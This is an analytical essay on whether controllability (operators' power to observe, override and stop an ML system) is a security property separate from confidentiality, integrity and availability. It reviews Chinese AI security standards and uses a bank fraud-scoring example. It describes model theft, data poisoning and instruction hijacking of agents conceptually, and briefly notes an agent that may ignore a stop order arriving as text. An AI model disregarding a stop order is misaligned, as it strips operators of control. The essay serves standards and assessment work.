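# Controllability as a security property of machine learning systems, and how it is assessed alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability

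## The three classic security properties and the idea of controllability

Controllability is the property of a machine learning system that lets an authorised person, or some other external agent, observe the system, intervene in it and bring it to a chosen safe state. In a safe state, the system does no further harm while it waits for a decision. Information security has traditionally focused on three other properties, often called the triad: confidentiality (the system does not reveal its secrets), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (it works when people need it). Some standards for machine learning now also require controllability, and an assessor, who judges a system against such a standard, has to decide what counts as evidence of it.

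An imaginary bank uses a machine learning model to score every outgoing payment for fraud risk, and its system then releases or blocks the payment automatically. The staff on duty are the system's operators, who can override a single decision, pause the whole system, or roll it back to an earlier version. Customers see only whether their money arrives.

### Algorithm, model and system

ITU's *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (2022), a technical report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines a machine learning algorithm roughly as a procedure that sets the parameters of a model from data, according to some criterion. Parameters are the internal variables that affect how a model computes its outputs. The algorithm produces the trained model, which for the bank is a file of numbers and a function that turns the details of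 a payment into a score. The deployed system is everything around that file: the data feeds, the threshold above which a score blocks a payment, the link to the payment network, the logs, the permissions and the staff screens.

The algorithm, the model and the running system each call for a different kind of assessment. Many banks could train with the same algorithm, and an assessor can study it from its code without seeing any payments. To assess the model, the assessor runs it on data not used in training and counts the errors. The same error rate is fairly harmless when an analyst reads the scores at leisure, but much less so when the scores control payments. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), notes in its definition of a prediction that decisions and actions can follow from one. An assessor can find out what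 follows from the bank's scores, and who can interrupt it, only by examining the running system, including its staff.

Most of the mechanisms for intervening are in the wider system rather than the model. A pause command, for example, can stop decisions from reaching the payment network without changing any of the model's parameters. Rollback is harder, because operators can restore last month's model if they kept the file, but this doesn't reverse payments that have already gone out.

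The literature does not always keep these terms apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that it uses "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably. This does little harm in a catalogue of attacks but can do a good deal in an assessment, because a finding that the algorithm is sound does not show whether the pause button works.

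In the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, an automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions, whereas an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, which means operating under the constraint of external intervention. The bank's system is automated and heteronomous because no one approves each payment, but the staff can step in.

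### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code defines all three properties of the triad in terms of information (*§ 3552. Definitions*). Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including the protection of personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes ensuring that information is authentic and that nobody can later disown it. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

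Model theft is an attack on confidentiality that does not require breaking into the bank's computers. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs, and trains his own model on the pairs until its outputs closely match the original's. Against the bank, this could mean making thousands of small payments between accounts he controls and noting which ones the system blocks. He can then use the copy to search privately for a fraudulent payment that would get through. Because the attack depends on volume, ITU recommends authentication and limits on the number and frequency of requests. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack model extraction and classify it as a privacy compromise.

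Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. A fraud ring might get stolen-card payments into a bank's training data with the label "legitimate", so that after the next retraining the model releases payments of that kind. The ring never touched the model file, so a check that the file is exactly the one the bank's engineers produced will pass, even though the training data had already lost its integrity. The triad sorts attacks by what they damage, so one technique can fall under several properties. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under both integrity and availability, because an attacker can use it to get a particular kind of input past the model or to make the model too bad for anyone to use.

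An attacker who only wants to exhaust the system can send inputs that take far more computation than usual. If enough of them arrive, ordinary payments time out in the queue. Vassilev and colleagues classify these energy-latency attacks as availability violations. The attacks work better against a language model that can produce very long answers than against a model that does the same arithmetic for every payment, which gives the attacker little to exploit.

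NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) shows how an assessment uses the triad in practice. For every type of information in a system, a US federal agency judges whether a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability would have a low, moderate or high impact. The system as a whole then takes the highest value that any of its information types has for each property. One of the worked examples is a power plant with a system that controls the distribution of electricity to a large military installation. The system holds sensor data, for which confidentiality does not apply and the other two ratings are high, and routine administrative data, which rates low throughout. The combined rating is low for confidentiality, high for integrity and high for availability. (The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate,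 because disclosure of the system's own workings could do harm.)

Under NIST's standard, a system that distributes electric power is rated by what could happen to its data. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own security categories, but "in the interest of simplification" it assumes that the information types already give an adequate worst case. That assumption seems reasonable when the danger is an intruder who corrupts a sensor reading, but weaker when the danger lies in the system's own decisions, because none of the ratings covers whether an engineer could halt the system. The standard also lets agencies add other "security designators" at their discretion, so even in 2004 the list of properties was not limited to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

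Others have since added to it. The index of attacks in Vassilev and colleagues has headings for supply chain attacks and for misuse of generative models. It has no heading for an operator's loss of control, but this is to be expected because the index lists what attackers do.

### From intervention to controllability

The bank lacks controllability if its system blocks a company's payroll and the staff who notice cannot release it. This can happen even when the system leaks no confidential information, runs on parameters that nobody has tampered with, and answers every request on time.

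The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as a property of AI systems "that allows a human or another external agent to intervene" in their functioning, as quoted in Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working glossary for the standards committee responsible for AI. This definition is easy to meet. It does not require the person or agent intervening to have authority, so read literally, it would include a system that any intruder could switch off. It also sets no requirements for time or for the system's condition afterwards.

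Control theory had a stricter notion of controllability long before anyone applied the word to machine learning. It describes a system by its state variables, quantities such as speed or temperature that change in response to inputs. According to Electropedia's *controllability* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can carry it from an initial state to a desired final state within a finite time. If this holds for every pair of states, the controllability is global. The bank needs much less than global controllability because only a handful of transitions matter to it, above all the one from "releasing payments" to "paused". But it also needs a specific time limit, since a finite time can be a year. If a payment becomes irrevocable after ten seconds, a pause that takes effect after eleven is too late to stop it.

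The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 has a related property, intervenability, that supplies some of what is missing. Its definition, as given by arc42, a reference site for software architects, is an operator's intervention "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". According to the same page, the key is that people can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical specification, adds that the person or agent in control must have authorisation. Combining these gives the fuller definition at the head of this section, which includes observation, authority and a safe state.

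A system can be controllable without a human approving every decision. Discussions of human-centred AI often connect controllability with keeping a "human in the loop" who can intervene in each decision cycle. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues instead that users should not need to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene routinely. This is the only workable arrangement for the bank, because its system is meant to decide faster than staff could. Staff will therefore seldom intervene, but they must be able to do so effectively when needed.

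Controllability may depend partly on the model itself or only on controls outside it. The bank can pause a scoring model with an external switch, whatever the model does. With an agent, a program in which a language model plans and uses tools, a stop order may arrive as more text for the model to process, in which case its effect depends partly on the model's training. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), writing about such agents in *Position*, define controllability as a deployed system's ability to yield to explicit authority while it runs, so that people can halt, override, redirect or constrain it even when their command conflicts with the task. They distinguish this from alignment, the training of models to follow human preferences and policies, arguing that a model can behave well in general and still fail to stop. The ISO/IEC definition covers both the scoring model and the agent because it doesn't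 specify how the intervention takes effect.

Controllability is less clearly a *security* property. ISO/IEC discusses it under trustworthiness, alongside robustness, reliability and explainability. The ITU report comes closer to treating it as one, because its six security objectives include "reliable and controllable functions", which human operators keep under their control at all times.

### Four meanings of control

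People in this field use "control" and "controllable" to mean at least four different things, so readers can mistake a promise of one in a document for a promise of another.

Control over information and access concerns who may read, change or query what. Jeon's glossary includes a similar international definition of security, under which each person or system gets the degree of data access that fits its authorisation. The triad largely covers this kind of control, which can even work against an operator. For example, if a bank restricts permissions tightly enough, nobody on the night shift may be authorised to pause the system.

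Control over a supplier or a technology means that the bank, or its country, does not depend on the consent of a vendor or a foreign government to keep using, repairing and replacing the model. The stock phrase for this in Chinese policy writing is *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable". A model built entirely within the country can meet this standard even if it has no pause function.

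Language model researchers often use "controllability" to mean control over what a model outputs. Li and colleagues describe a long line of work on controllable text generation, which steers text toward a chosen topic, style or sentiment, and they note that this steering usually acts only on the next fragment of text. If the bank had a chatbot to explain blocked payments, this control could keep it polite and on topic, but it would not unblock the payments.

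The main subject here is an operator's power to intervene in a running system: to see what it is doing, override it, pause it and undo what can still be undone. "Controllability" without qualification refers only to this power.

Even careful writers easily mix these meanings. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from a security studies centre in Beijing, distinguishes two dimensions of "loss of control". In one, the system no longer operates according to established rules or human intentions. In the other, humans lose the ability to manipulate and manage it. Either can occur without the other. If the bank's model starts to block legitimate wages and the staff correct it within a minute, only the first has occurred. The second occurs alone when the model performs perfectly but the pause button doesn't work, and perhaps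 nobody will know. The same glossary later uses the output meaning, quoting a Chinese governance framework on guardrails that ensure the "controllability" of generated content.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against adversaries and "safety" for freedom from harm more generally, including accidents. An operator's ability to stop a malfunctioning system sounds like safety, so it can seem misplaced in a security standard. This problem hardly arises in Chinese, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both.

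The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The English translation of CESI (2019), a white paper on AI security standards from an institute under China's industry ministry, includes a note on this ambiguity and defaults to "security" in debatable cases. In its preface, Xi Jinping therefore calls for "the security, reliability, and control" of artificial intelligence. Six years later, the Tsinghua glossary translated a nearly identical Chinese phrase as "safe, reliable, and controllable". Both translations are acceptable, but neither makes clear which kind of control is meant.

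The double meaning helps explain how the Chinese standards that list controllability could do so without argument. It does not show why the drafters wanted the property there, and they might well have included it even if they had a separate word for each idea. The double meaning more certainly affects readers abroad, who will expect a translated Chinese standard with "security assessment" in its title to contain requirements about attackers. They may be surprised to find others about malfunctions, emergency stops and the people on duty.

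## How Chinese security standards came to include controllability

Most Chinese security standards for machine learning come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its experts have been inconsistent about whether controllability is a security property. In 2019 they listed it among the traditional security properties but left it out of their definition of AI security a page later. By 2023 they had dropped it from the list. In 2025 a provincial association reintroduced the term in a standard that requires several of the mechanisms an operator needs to control a system but doesn't award points for them.

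### The 2019 white paper

The *AI security standardization white paper*, whose preface quotes Xi Jinping, bases its account of AI security on five attributes. The English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls them "traditional cybersecurity attributes": confidentiality, integrity, availability, controllability and non-deniability. (Non-deniability means that nobody can later deny having taken an action, which the U.S. Code treats as part of integrity.) The drafters therefore took controllability from ordinary cybersecurity and did not have to argue for it.

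They argued that the traditional list of security properties is too short for AI, and they matched each new problem with a property: fairness for biased algorithms, transparency for black-box models, robustness for flawed algorithms, and "a focus on controllability" for the abuse of AI.

The drafters mostly use "abuse" to mean people using AI against other people. Their examples include criminals who used speech synthesis to impersonate their victims' relatives, and a university team's program that could read a login verification code within 0.05 seconds. They also cite a broader scheme from a draft ISO/IEC report, which defines misuse as relying on AI too much, disuse as relying on it too little, and abuse as building it with too little respect for the interests of end users.

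Controllability then comes fourth in a numbered list of eight attributes, as "the ability to control AI assets" to prevent intentional or unintentional abuse. The bank would satisfy this if it could keep a dishonest employee from using the fraud model to work out which stolen cards are still safe to use. A wrongly blocked payroll is harder to fit under this definition, because nobody has abused anything. One could call the bank's overreliance on its system unintentional abuse, but that stretches the phrase considerably.

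According to the white paper, controllability includes verifiability and predictability. Verifiability means that a system keeps records and that people can test whether its models work, but the paper does not define predictability. Neither component involves stopping anything. Other entries cover some of what an operator would look for under controllability. Transparency includes traceability, and availability includes recoverability, the ability to get a system running again quickly after an incident. The staff trying to release the payroll need almost the opposite of recoverability. An assessor using this list would check the bank's logs under controllability and its recovery plan under availability, and would have no obvious place to check the pause button.

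The definition of AI security follows the list. It covers measures against attacks, illegal use and accidents, and ends with a guarantee of "integrity, confidentiality, availability, robustness, transparency, fairness, and privacy". The guarantee includes all eight numbered attributes except controllability. The sentence that introduces the list also omits controllability. It describes confidentiality, integrity and availability as the traditional attributes, and robustness, transparency and fairness as the additions.

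The drafters do not explain why they left out controllability, but the omission probably resulted from how they put the definition together. They say they based it on the definition in China's Cybersecurity Law, which names integrity, confidentiality and availability, and they evidently added the properties that AI had made newly important. Controllability was not in the law's definition and was not new, so it could easily have been left out. They may also have thought that the words "illegal use" already covered abuse.

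The same gap appears in the white paper's plans for future standards. For testing, the paper gives priority to algorithm robustness, application trustworthiness, privacy protection and dataset security. It also proposes a standard for running AI services after launch, with guidance on emergency response, but the stated purpose of that standard is business continuity.

### The national standard for machine learning algorithms

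The white paper also recommended a standard for evaluating the security of algorithms and models. Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021) completed a draft, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, on 27 July 2021. The drafting organisations included Tsinghua University, the national computer emergency response team, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. TC260 took public comments from 4 August to 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*.

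The introduction to the English translation of Shangguan and colleagues describes the draft as guidelines for developers and procedures for assessing how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. Digital Policy Alert's summary covers security risks and safety measures in development and design. Neither mentions operators, but both are only a few lines long.

The Chinese authorities issued the final version, GB/T 42888-2023, on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a reference for their own assessments. According to Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), a commercial translation, it covers both algorithms and the services that use them, from design to decommissioning. An "algorithm provider" is any organisation that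 uses machine learning algorithms to implement specific functions, so the bank would count as one even if it had bought its fraud model from somebody else.

The standard's scope has room for operator control, but the standard does not define controllability. The only terms it defines are machine learning algorithm, algorithm provider, algorithmic recommendation service and algorithm life cycle. It also has no normative references (other standards that readers must apply along with it), so it does not import the ISO/IEC definition. Controllability does not appear in the headings either, though the standard may still have rules on it under a broad heading such as "Security requirements". Any such rule would have to include its own explanation of the term.

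The contents page of Shangguan, Hao and colleagues' *Information security technology* (2023), a draft translation of the same standard, lists the technical requirements for algorithms on pages 2 to 5. The requirements for services and the methods for assessing them both start on page 9, so the requirements take up a page at most. Two annexes on recommendation services fill pages 14 to 28, about half the document. They apply to internet services that generate, rank, filter or push information to users. The bank's fraud system does none of this, so the only rules on services that apply to it are the requirements on page 9.

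*人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (Yao, Shangguan et al., 2023), the successor to the 2019 white paper, announced the standard three months before it came out, calling it China's first national standard on AI security. Shangguan and at least three other drafters of the standard also worked on the white paper, so its list of security properties is fair evidence of what the committee's experts had in mind at the time. The list starts with confidentiality, integrity, availability and resistance to malicious attacks, then adds reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy.

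Controllability appears only as part of other properties. Transparency means that an AI stays "visible and controllable" (可见、可控) during design, training, testing and deployment, but the explanation covers only access to information. Users can find out a model's structure, parameters, inputs and outputs when they need to, and people can audit and trace its development. Explainability similarly makes AI easier for humans to manage and control. Understanding a model helps people control it, but the bank's staff could know exactly why the model blocked the payroll and still have no way to release it. The four stages also end at deployment, and an operator's work begins at about that point.

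Yao and colleagues still treat abuse as a risk, such as when property managers force residents to use facial recognition at the entrance, but they no longer name a corresponding security property. They knew that others used the term "controllability", because they list it among the concerns of international standards on trustworthiness. They also note that documents define security properties differently and that the field needs agreed measures. The omission therefore looks more like unfinished classification than a decision that operators' control is unimportant.

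### A policy phrase and a plan based on risks

Chinese drafters also encounter "controllable" in the policy phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), or "secure and controllable". The National Security Law of 2015 makes this a goal for core network and information technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors. The phrase is general enough to mean either independence from foreign suppliers or an operator's power to stop a system. Drafters can use it without committing to either meaning, so an assessor who finds it in a standard's introduction can infer little about the tests the standard contains.

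TC260 has meanwhile begun to plan its standards around risks, starting from its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which is meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers on preventing AI safety risks. In early 2025 the committee invited comments on a system of standards to support the framework. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, this plan covers three kinds of risk inherent in AI (in models and algorithms, in data, and in systems) and four kinds that arise from its application.

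A plan of this sort doesn't need a property called controllability, as long as somebody names loss of control as a risk and assigns a standard to it. But loss of control fits awkwardly into the intrinsic categories, because the model, the data and the software may all be working correctly when the bank's night shift lacks permission to pause payments.

### Four indicators and four levels

The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (T/CSAS 0030-2025), a specification for assessing the security of AI algorithms, gives its aim in the introduction as ensuring the security, reliability and controllability of AI technology. The association published it on 28 November 2025, and it took effect a month later. It is a voluntary standard from a provincial body, with a print run of 200 copies, so it is better evidence of how Chinese drafters can turn this aim into a score than of what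 Chinese companies do.

A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group led the drafting. According to the drafting notes, the association's *人工智算法安全评估规范 编制说明* (2025), the standard builds on the structure and assessment process of GB/T 42888-2023 and extends them to deep learning and large models. The notes cite controllability as a benefit under both the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, but do not explain what would show that an algorithm is controllable.

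The standard distinguishes discriminative algorithms, which sort inputs into classes, from generative ones, which produce new text, images or other data. The bank's fraud model is discriminative, and a chatbot that explained blocked payments would be generative. An assessment should include at least four indicators:

- The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The attacks use adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that lead a model to the wrong output.
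- The refusal rate is the share of certain inputs that a generative model declines to answer. In the standard's worked example, these are questions that ask for prohibited content.
- The degree of model theft is the share of inputs in a dataset on which an attacker's copy gives the same output as the original.
- The average number of attack queries is how many times an attacker has to query the model, on average, for an attack to succeed.

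Each indicator can place an algorithm in one of four levels. Assessors are supposed to set the thresholds for each application, from users' needs or expert knowledge, but the standard gives an example:

| Indicator | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (discriminative only) | above 30% | at most 30% | at most 10% | at most 5% |
| Refusal rate (generative only) | below 30% | at least 30% | at least 90% | at least 95% |
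| Degree of model theft | above 30% | at most 30% | at most 10% | at most 5% |
| Average attack queries | fewer than 5 | at least 5 | at least 10 | at least 30 |

Some of these thresholds do not work well even for their own purpose. The bank's system gives outsiders one of two answers, release or block. A thief whose "copy" always gives the more common answer will match it at least half the time without having learned anything. The theft figure for the best available copy therefore can't fall below 50%, and the fraud model stays at the basic level on this indicator however well the bank guards it. The refusal rate has the opposite weakness, because a chatbot that refuses every question scores 100%. (The standard does at least exclude timeouts caused by network or system faults, so an outage does not count as a refusal.)

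The standard also describes the levels in words. The basic level is for low-risk uses with no sensitive data. The strict level is for national security, military and similar uses, and it calls for the tightest defences and emergency mechanisms, together with auditing and controllability over the algorithm's whole life cycle. Controllability appears only in the description of this level. Yet all four indicators measure how well a model withstands attackers or prohibited requests, and none of them would change if the operator lost the ability to stop the model. The list of indicators is open-ended, so an assessor could add one for this ability, but the standard does not supply it.

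### Requirements that carry no points

Apart from the score, the Sichuan association sets requirements for each stage of an algorithm's life cycle, each with a method of assessment. Several of these requirements directly concern an operator's control.

Discriminative algorithms must log key operations and decisions, and generative algorithms must log inputs, model parameters and outputs. Assessors check a generative system's logs by simulating an abnormal case and trying to trace it back through the records. This is a better test than checking that a log file exists, because it shows whether someone could reconstruct an event from the log, though not whether staff could have followed the event as it happened.

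The standard requires rollback only for discriminative algorithms. The provider must manage versions so that it can return to a safe state when an update goes wrong, and assessors must verify that the return is quick and safe. The corresponding clause for generative algorithms calls for an emergency plan and testing before an update, but doesn't mention returning to the previous version. The standard gives no reason for the difference, and it's hard to think of one. If an update made the bank's chatbot give customers false information about their accounts, returning to the previous version would be the natural first step.

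For generative algorithms, the output must have "a certain" controllability and explainability (一定的可控性和可解释性). Assessors test this by running the model under different conditions and checking how flexible the control mechanism is. The requirement applies to control over what a model writes and does not cover who can switch it off.

The requirement closest to a stop function also applies only to generative algorithms. During testing, the provider must verify that emergency interruption works when the model generates harmful or wrong content. Assessors simulate such a case and check that the mechanism takes effect in time and blocks the generation. They can combine this with simulated faults and attacks, and they record both the interruption and the recovery. Seeing the generation stop in such a test is much stronger evidence than reading a description of a stop function in a manual.

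The interruption test still has large gaps. It requires interruption "in time" but does not specify how quickly. It does not require a person to take part, so an automatic filter that cuts off a harmful answer could pass. The trigger is also always bad content, whereas an operator may need to stop a system whose outputs look fine, for example because the bank has just learned that somebody has stolen the credentials for its payment network.

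The interruption test doesn't apply to the bank's fraud model because the model is discriminative. Its provider must monitor inputs and outputs and prepare emergency plans, and assessors simulate an incident to see whether the plan is workable. A good assessor could insist that the exercise include pausing the payments. But the bank could also meet the written requirements by showing that it can restore last month's model, without showing that anyone on duty can pause the current one.

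The rules on permissions have a similar bias. Assessors simulate users with different levels of access and check that the system turns away those without authorisation, but they are not required to check that someone with authorisation is available at any hour. An annex on risks likewise lists only one danger for the operation stage, a configuration conflict with other software. Its closest reference to a loss of control is in the section on development, which says that abnormal outputs from black-box models are hard to correct quickly.

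Assessors must report the problems they find, with a risk rating and proposed repairs, so a failed interruption test would appear in the report but would not lower the score.

### What the weighted score can hide

The score is a weighted average of the points assessors give each indicator. Experts should set the weights using the Delphi method, submitting ratings over several rounds until they roughly agree. If no experts are available, all indicators can count equally.

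An annex works through the assessment of a large text-generating model. It uses two indicators, leaving out the average number of attack queries even though the table of thresholds includes it for generative models. The model refused 96% of the prohibited questions, for 96 points. The assessors then trained a copy with the same architecture on the model's outputs, and the two agreed on 5% of the test set, for 95 points. Five experts settled on a weight of 0.5 for each indicator after three rounds, which is the weighting the model would have received without them. The total is:

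0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 95 = 95.5

The annex places the model at the strict level because its score falls between 75 and 100. The standard describes that level as requiring controllability over the whole life cycle, but the example has no result for logs or emergency interruption.

Averaging can hide a poor result even on a property that the standard does measure. The standard has no formula for converting a theft percentage into points, but 5% theft earns 95 points, which suggests subtracting the percentage from 100. If the copy had agreed with the original on 40% of the test set, the theft score would be 60 and the total would be 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 60 = 78, still the strict level. In the table of thresholds, 40% theft on its own is basic, the lowest level.

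With equal weights, a model reaches the strict level whenever its refusal rate exceeds its theft figure by at least 50 percentage points. For example, a model that refuses 80% of prohibited questions and has a theft figure of 25% scores 77.5 points. Both results are only at the "standard" level in the table, the second lowest, but their average puts the model at the strict level, the highest. So part of the problem is that the score bands don't match the thresholds, which better weights would not fix.

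A more cautious rule would give the model the lowest level that any of its indicators reaches, much as NIST rates a federal system by its worst case. The Sichuan standard seems to permit this, since it lets assessors place each indicator in a level first and then combine the results, and doesn't specify how to combine them. Under the lowest-level rule, the model with 40% theft would be rated basic.

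Adding an indicator for controllability would not help much if it went into the same average. Suppose the assessors gave a weight of 0.2 to a stop test and 0.4 to each of the existing indicators, and the stop command failed every time. The model from the annex would score 0.4 × 96 + 0.4 × 95 + 0.2 × 0 = 76.4, and would still be rated strict. High resistance to theft does not make up for a stop command that doesn't work, so a stop test makes more sense as a condition a system must pass before it can receive a high level.

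### Drafts on agents

The tests in the Sichuan standard largely leave out what happens after either kind of algorithm produces an output, but agents also act on their outputs. TC260 was working on agent security by May 2026, when the agenda for one of its standards weeks, reproduced in SESEC (2026), listed drafts on general security requirements for AI agent applications, grading the security of AI applications, and assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities.

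An interruption test written for a chatbot would transfer poorly to an agent. When a chatbot stops generating text, the harmful answer stops too. But if the bank gave an agent access to its payment network, the agent might already have sent a payment instruction when the stop command arrived. The payment would then be an in-flight action, one that has begun and may still complete. Even after seeing the text stop, the assessor would have to check the payment network to find out whether the payment had stopped too.

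## Whether controllability is a separate property: the theoretical case

If an agent has already sent a payment when the stop command arrives, an assessor can describe the failure in two ways. The assessor can say that the stop function was unavailable when staff needed it, which the triad covers, or that the bank lacked controllability, a further property that the triad leaves out. The choice matters in practice because an assessor who works only from the triad will look for leaks, tampering and outages, and may find none.

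### The case for reducing controllability to the triad

A stop command is information that travels along a control channel, the path by which an operator's command reaches the system and takes effect. An attacker who forges or alters the command violates integrity, and one who blocks or delays it violates availability. The same applies to the reports that come back, since a false status display is an integrity failure and a blank one is an availability failure. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has an entry on blocking messages in industrial plants that covers both command messages and reporting messages, which carry readings.

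The reduction can also cover harder cases. A pause button that does nothing when pressed is an availability failure. So is a pause that takes effect a second too late, because the U.S. Code's definition of availability includes timeliness. If nobody on the night shift has permission to pause payments, authorised use of the pause function is unavailable at night.

Another argument for keeping the list short is practical. An assessor who records one broken pause button as both a loss of availability and a loss of controllability has counted the same fault twice. Drafters who start adding properties also tend to keep adding them, as the eight attributes in the 2019 Chinese white paper suggest. On this view, the bank should list its control channel as an asset, rate it high for integrity and availability, and test it like any other asset.

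This is good advice whichever view is right, and following it would catch a large share of real failures, though it may not catch all of them.

### Where the reduction runs out

Suppose the bank's staff notice a wave of fraudulent payments and press pause. The command is authentic and arrives unaltered within a fifth of a second, and the system immediately stops releasing payments. But it had been releasing 50 a second, and each takes ten seconds to settle, so about 500 are already on the payment network, where the bank cannot recall them. Nobody has leaked, altered or blocked anything in the fraud system or the control channel, yet the staff cannot prevent the loss.

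The bank never had a recall function, and availability is a property of something that exists or that somebody has promised. A defender of the reduction can therefore call recall "unavailable" only after deciding that the bank ought to have it. The defender must also specify which payments recall covers, how fast it must work, who may use it and what state the payments should end up in. These details make up a controllability requirement, so classing the failure as one of availability means including that whole requirement in the definition of availability.

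Agents cause a second difficulty, because the reduction depends on there being a distinct control channel to rate. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on language models to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. If the bank's agent reads customers' emails, a stop order sent as text arrives in the same stream as the emails. Even if the order arrives intact and on time, the model may carry on. The off-switch game is a mathematical model of when a machine would have reason to accept such an order. The bank can restore a separate channel by cutting off the agent's access to the payment network from outside, but the control then comes from the cut-off rather than the message.

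Operators can also keep control of a system that has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a thief copies the fraud model, it is no longer confidential, but the staff can still pause it. If a fraud ring poisons the training data, the model loses its integrity, but the staff can still override its decisions and restore last month's version. A paused system is unavailable to customers but entirely under the operators' control.

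So neither the triad nor controllability implies the other, but they are connected. An attacker who breaks the integrity or availability of the control channel usually takes away control as well. A sound control channel is necessary for controllability but not sufficient.

### Parker's "possession or control"

The argument that the triad is incomplete began outside machine learning. Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, cited an earlier paper's view that the triad was a "dangerously oversimplified definition" of information security because it omits many kinds of loss. He later proposed six properties, now known as the Parkerian hexad, adding authenticity, utility, and "possession or control" to the original three.

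The name of this last property suggests that controllability derives directly from it. *The CIA triad revisited* (2019), a post on a security blog, illustrates the property with a police officer who seizes someone's computer to search it. The owner loses possession before the police have read any files. If the disk is encrypted and the owner has a backup, confidentiality and availability may both be intact, and nobody has altered the data. Such cases support the claim in *Introduction to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a textbook from Taylor & Francis, that the six elements do not overlap.

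Parker's property concerns who holds the information, whereas an operator's control concerns what a running system does next. If a thief steals a laptop with an encrypted copy of the fraud model, the bank has lost possession of that copy, but its staff can still pause payments. Conversely, the pause button may fail even though the model has never left the bank's data centre. The 2019 white paper's "ability to control AI assets" is much closer to Parker's idea than to an operator's control.

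The hexad is therefore a precedent for widening the triad, but not for adding controllability. It also shows how hard it is to replace the triad. Otto, whose master's thesis *Possession* calls possession the overlooked element of information security, notes that the triad is still popular some three decades after Parker's proposal.

### Loss of control in industrial systems

Engineers who run power stations and waterworks have had to take operators' control more seriously. MITRE ATT&CK has a separate version for industrial control systems, and its list of the harms that attackers cause there has one entry for loss of availability and six others for what operators can see and command:

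| | What operators can see | What operators can command |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary interruption | Denial of View | Denial of Control |
| Sustained interruption | Loss of View | Loss of Control |
| Interference | Manipulation of View | Manipulation of Control |

Two further entries, Loss of Protection and Loss of Safety, cover attacks on the functions that respond to faults and bring a process to a predetermined safe condition. Together, the entries cover observing the system, intervening in it and reaching a safe state, so they match the parts of controllability fairly well.

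MITRE's definitions also separate control from availability. Loss of availability means the owner cannot deliver products or services. MITRE ATT&CK's *Denial of Control* (2020) describes operators being shut out of a process that may still be running, though not necessarily in a desired state. In 2017, for example, Dallas's warning sirens remained available during a false alarm, but staff at the city's emergency management headquarters could not switch them off.

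Denial of control ends when the attacker's interference ends, whereas MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) describes a sustained or runaway condition in which operators cannot issue commands even after the attacker has gone. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers overwrote the firmware of devices that linked control rooms to equipment, and engineers had to restore much of the power by hand. The difference matters to an assessor because a bank that must wait thirty seconds before it can pause payments has a different problem from one that must first rebuild its control software.

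These entries only partly support treating controllability as a separate property. MITRE's introduction to the list describes all of the harms as affecting the "integrity and availability of control system operations", which is more or less the reductionist view. The attackers in Ukraine took control away by altering firmware, which violates integrity. MITRE recommends backups, redundant services and a separate communications channel for operators, all of which protect the control channel or help to restore it. The catalogue therefore supports the reductionist account of how attackers take control away, but it also supports using a separate property to describe what the operators have lost. An assessor has to look for that loss when no attacker was involved.

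### NIST's fourth objective

For attacks on generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective, misuse enablement, to the three that match the triad. It means getting around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use. For example, someone might trick the bank's chatbot into writing a convincing phishing email. That person has not stolen the chatbot's data or slowed it for anyone else, and its output may still be accurate.

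The addition of misuse shows that a security taxonomy can grow when its existing objectives don't describe an attack well. Misuse is also the closest category in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to an operator's loss of control, though not very close, because the owner can still switch the chatbot off after its restrictions fail. Vassilev and colleagues mostly use "control" to describe an attacker's control over training data, model parameters, source code, or the documents a model reads while it works. An attacker who hijacks an agent by planting instructions on a web page controls one of those documents, and the taxonomy classifies the attack by the attacker's objective.

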